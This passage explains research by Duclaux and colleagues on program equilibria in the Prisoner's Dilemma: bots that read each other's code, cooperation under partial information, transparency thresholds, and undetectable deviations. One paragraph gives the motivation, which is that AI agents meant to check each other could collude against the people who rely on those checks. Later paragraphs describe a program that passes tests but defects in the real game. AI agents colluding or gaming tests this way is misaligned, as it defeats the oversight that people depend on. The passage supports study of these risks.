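With CIMCIC and its mirror image also in the library, every population reached full cooperation again. CIMCIC plays the same role as DUPOC, but DupocTrollBot doesn't defect against it. Two CIMCICs form a cooperative equilibrium by themselves, so DUPOC is no longer part of every such equilibrium. Adding CliqueBot, which the library lacks, would have the same effect. DUPOC was therefore special in the original library because no other unexploitable program there cooperated with its own copy.

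The unsolved proof-length problem matters less. If proofs of failed searches do fit within the budget, the original library has two more partially cooperative equilibria, and 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation.

### When programs receive only part of the information

A player may not want to reveal a program's full source code, or may be able to show only how it behaves in some tests. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program, instead of its opponent's code, a list of the probabilities that the opponent is each program in the library. The program applies its usual rule to each possible opponent, and cooperates if the ones it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, the caution parameter.

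For example, suppose a version of DUPOC with α = 0.8 learns that its opponent is CooperateBot with probability 0.5, another DUPOC with probability 0.4 and DefectBot with probability 0.1. If it can prove that the first two would cooperate, it cooperates, because their total probability of 0.9 exceeds α. It then gets 0 if the opponent is DefectBot, so this version of DUPOC is exploitable even though its proofs are sound.

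The transparency level *t* is the average fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. It is 0 if the information is useless and 1 if it identifies the opponent exactly. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so a level of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits, slightly less than the uncertainty between three equally likely programs.

Duclaux and colleagues compared two sources of information. Behavioural signals make it hard to distinguish programs that act alike against most of the library, while syntactic signals make it hard to distinguish programs with similar code. In both cases, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at a certain level of transparency:

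| Caution α | Level needed with behavioural signals | Level needed with syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above this level, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. More cautious programs need more information, and programs that require certainty need to identify their opponent exactly. These sharp thresholds again depend on proofs of failed searches not fitting within the budget. If such proofs do fit, full cooperation can appear at low transparency, disappear and then return at a higher level.

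Duclaux and colleagues did this work because of AI agents that are supposed to check each other. If such agents cooperate, they could be colluding against the people who rely on those checks, so Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling what the agents can learn about each other. Their evidence comes from eight short programs, and they say much remains to be done before the theory applies to large neural networks.

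### When partial information changes nothing

Even a lot of information about an opponent may not support cooperation if it is the wrong kind. Suppose each program receives only the length of its opponent's source code, and there are both cooperating and defecting programs of every length. A player can then replace a cooperating program with a defecting one of the same length, and the opponent's program can't respond to the change.

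Duclaux and colleagues call such changes undetectable deviations. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program *p* they could submit, every input it could receive and every action, some other program takes that action on that input while giving the opponent exactly the same information as *p*. If both players have undetectable deviations, equilibria in which neither player randomises have exactly the same possible outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

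The proof is short. Suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. Player 1 can switch to a program that defects on the input it receives but gives player 2's program the same input as before. Player 2's program still cooperates, so player 1 gets 4 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

If player 2 can't read player 1's program and learns only how it acts on certain test inputs, player 1 can submit one that passes every test and defects on any other input. The tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. DepthBot's opponent exploited the same weakness.

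A program might also receive just one number that measures how different the two programs are. Oesterheld and four co-authors studied such games in 2023. According to Duclaux and colleagues, each program in these games uses the number to choose a probability of cooperating. A simple program would cooperate if the difference is at most 0.1, where 0 means the programs are identical. Two copies of this program cooperate, but a player who switches to a sufficiently different program faces defection.

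This resembles CliqueBot with some tolerance, so an extra space need not prevent cooperation. But someone can exploit the tolerance by changing only the instruction that returns C, since the code may still be 95 per cent the same. The edited program defects, the original still cooperates, and the edited program's player gets 4. To prevent this, the measure has to give enough weight to how the two programs act against each other, even when the rest of their code is identical.
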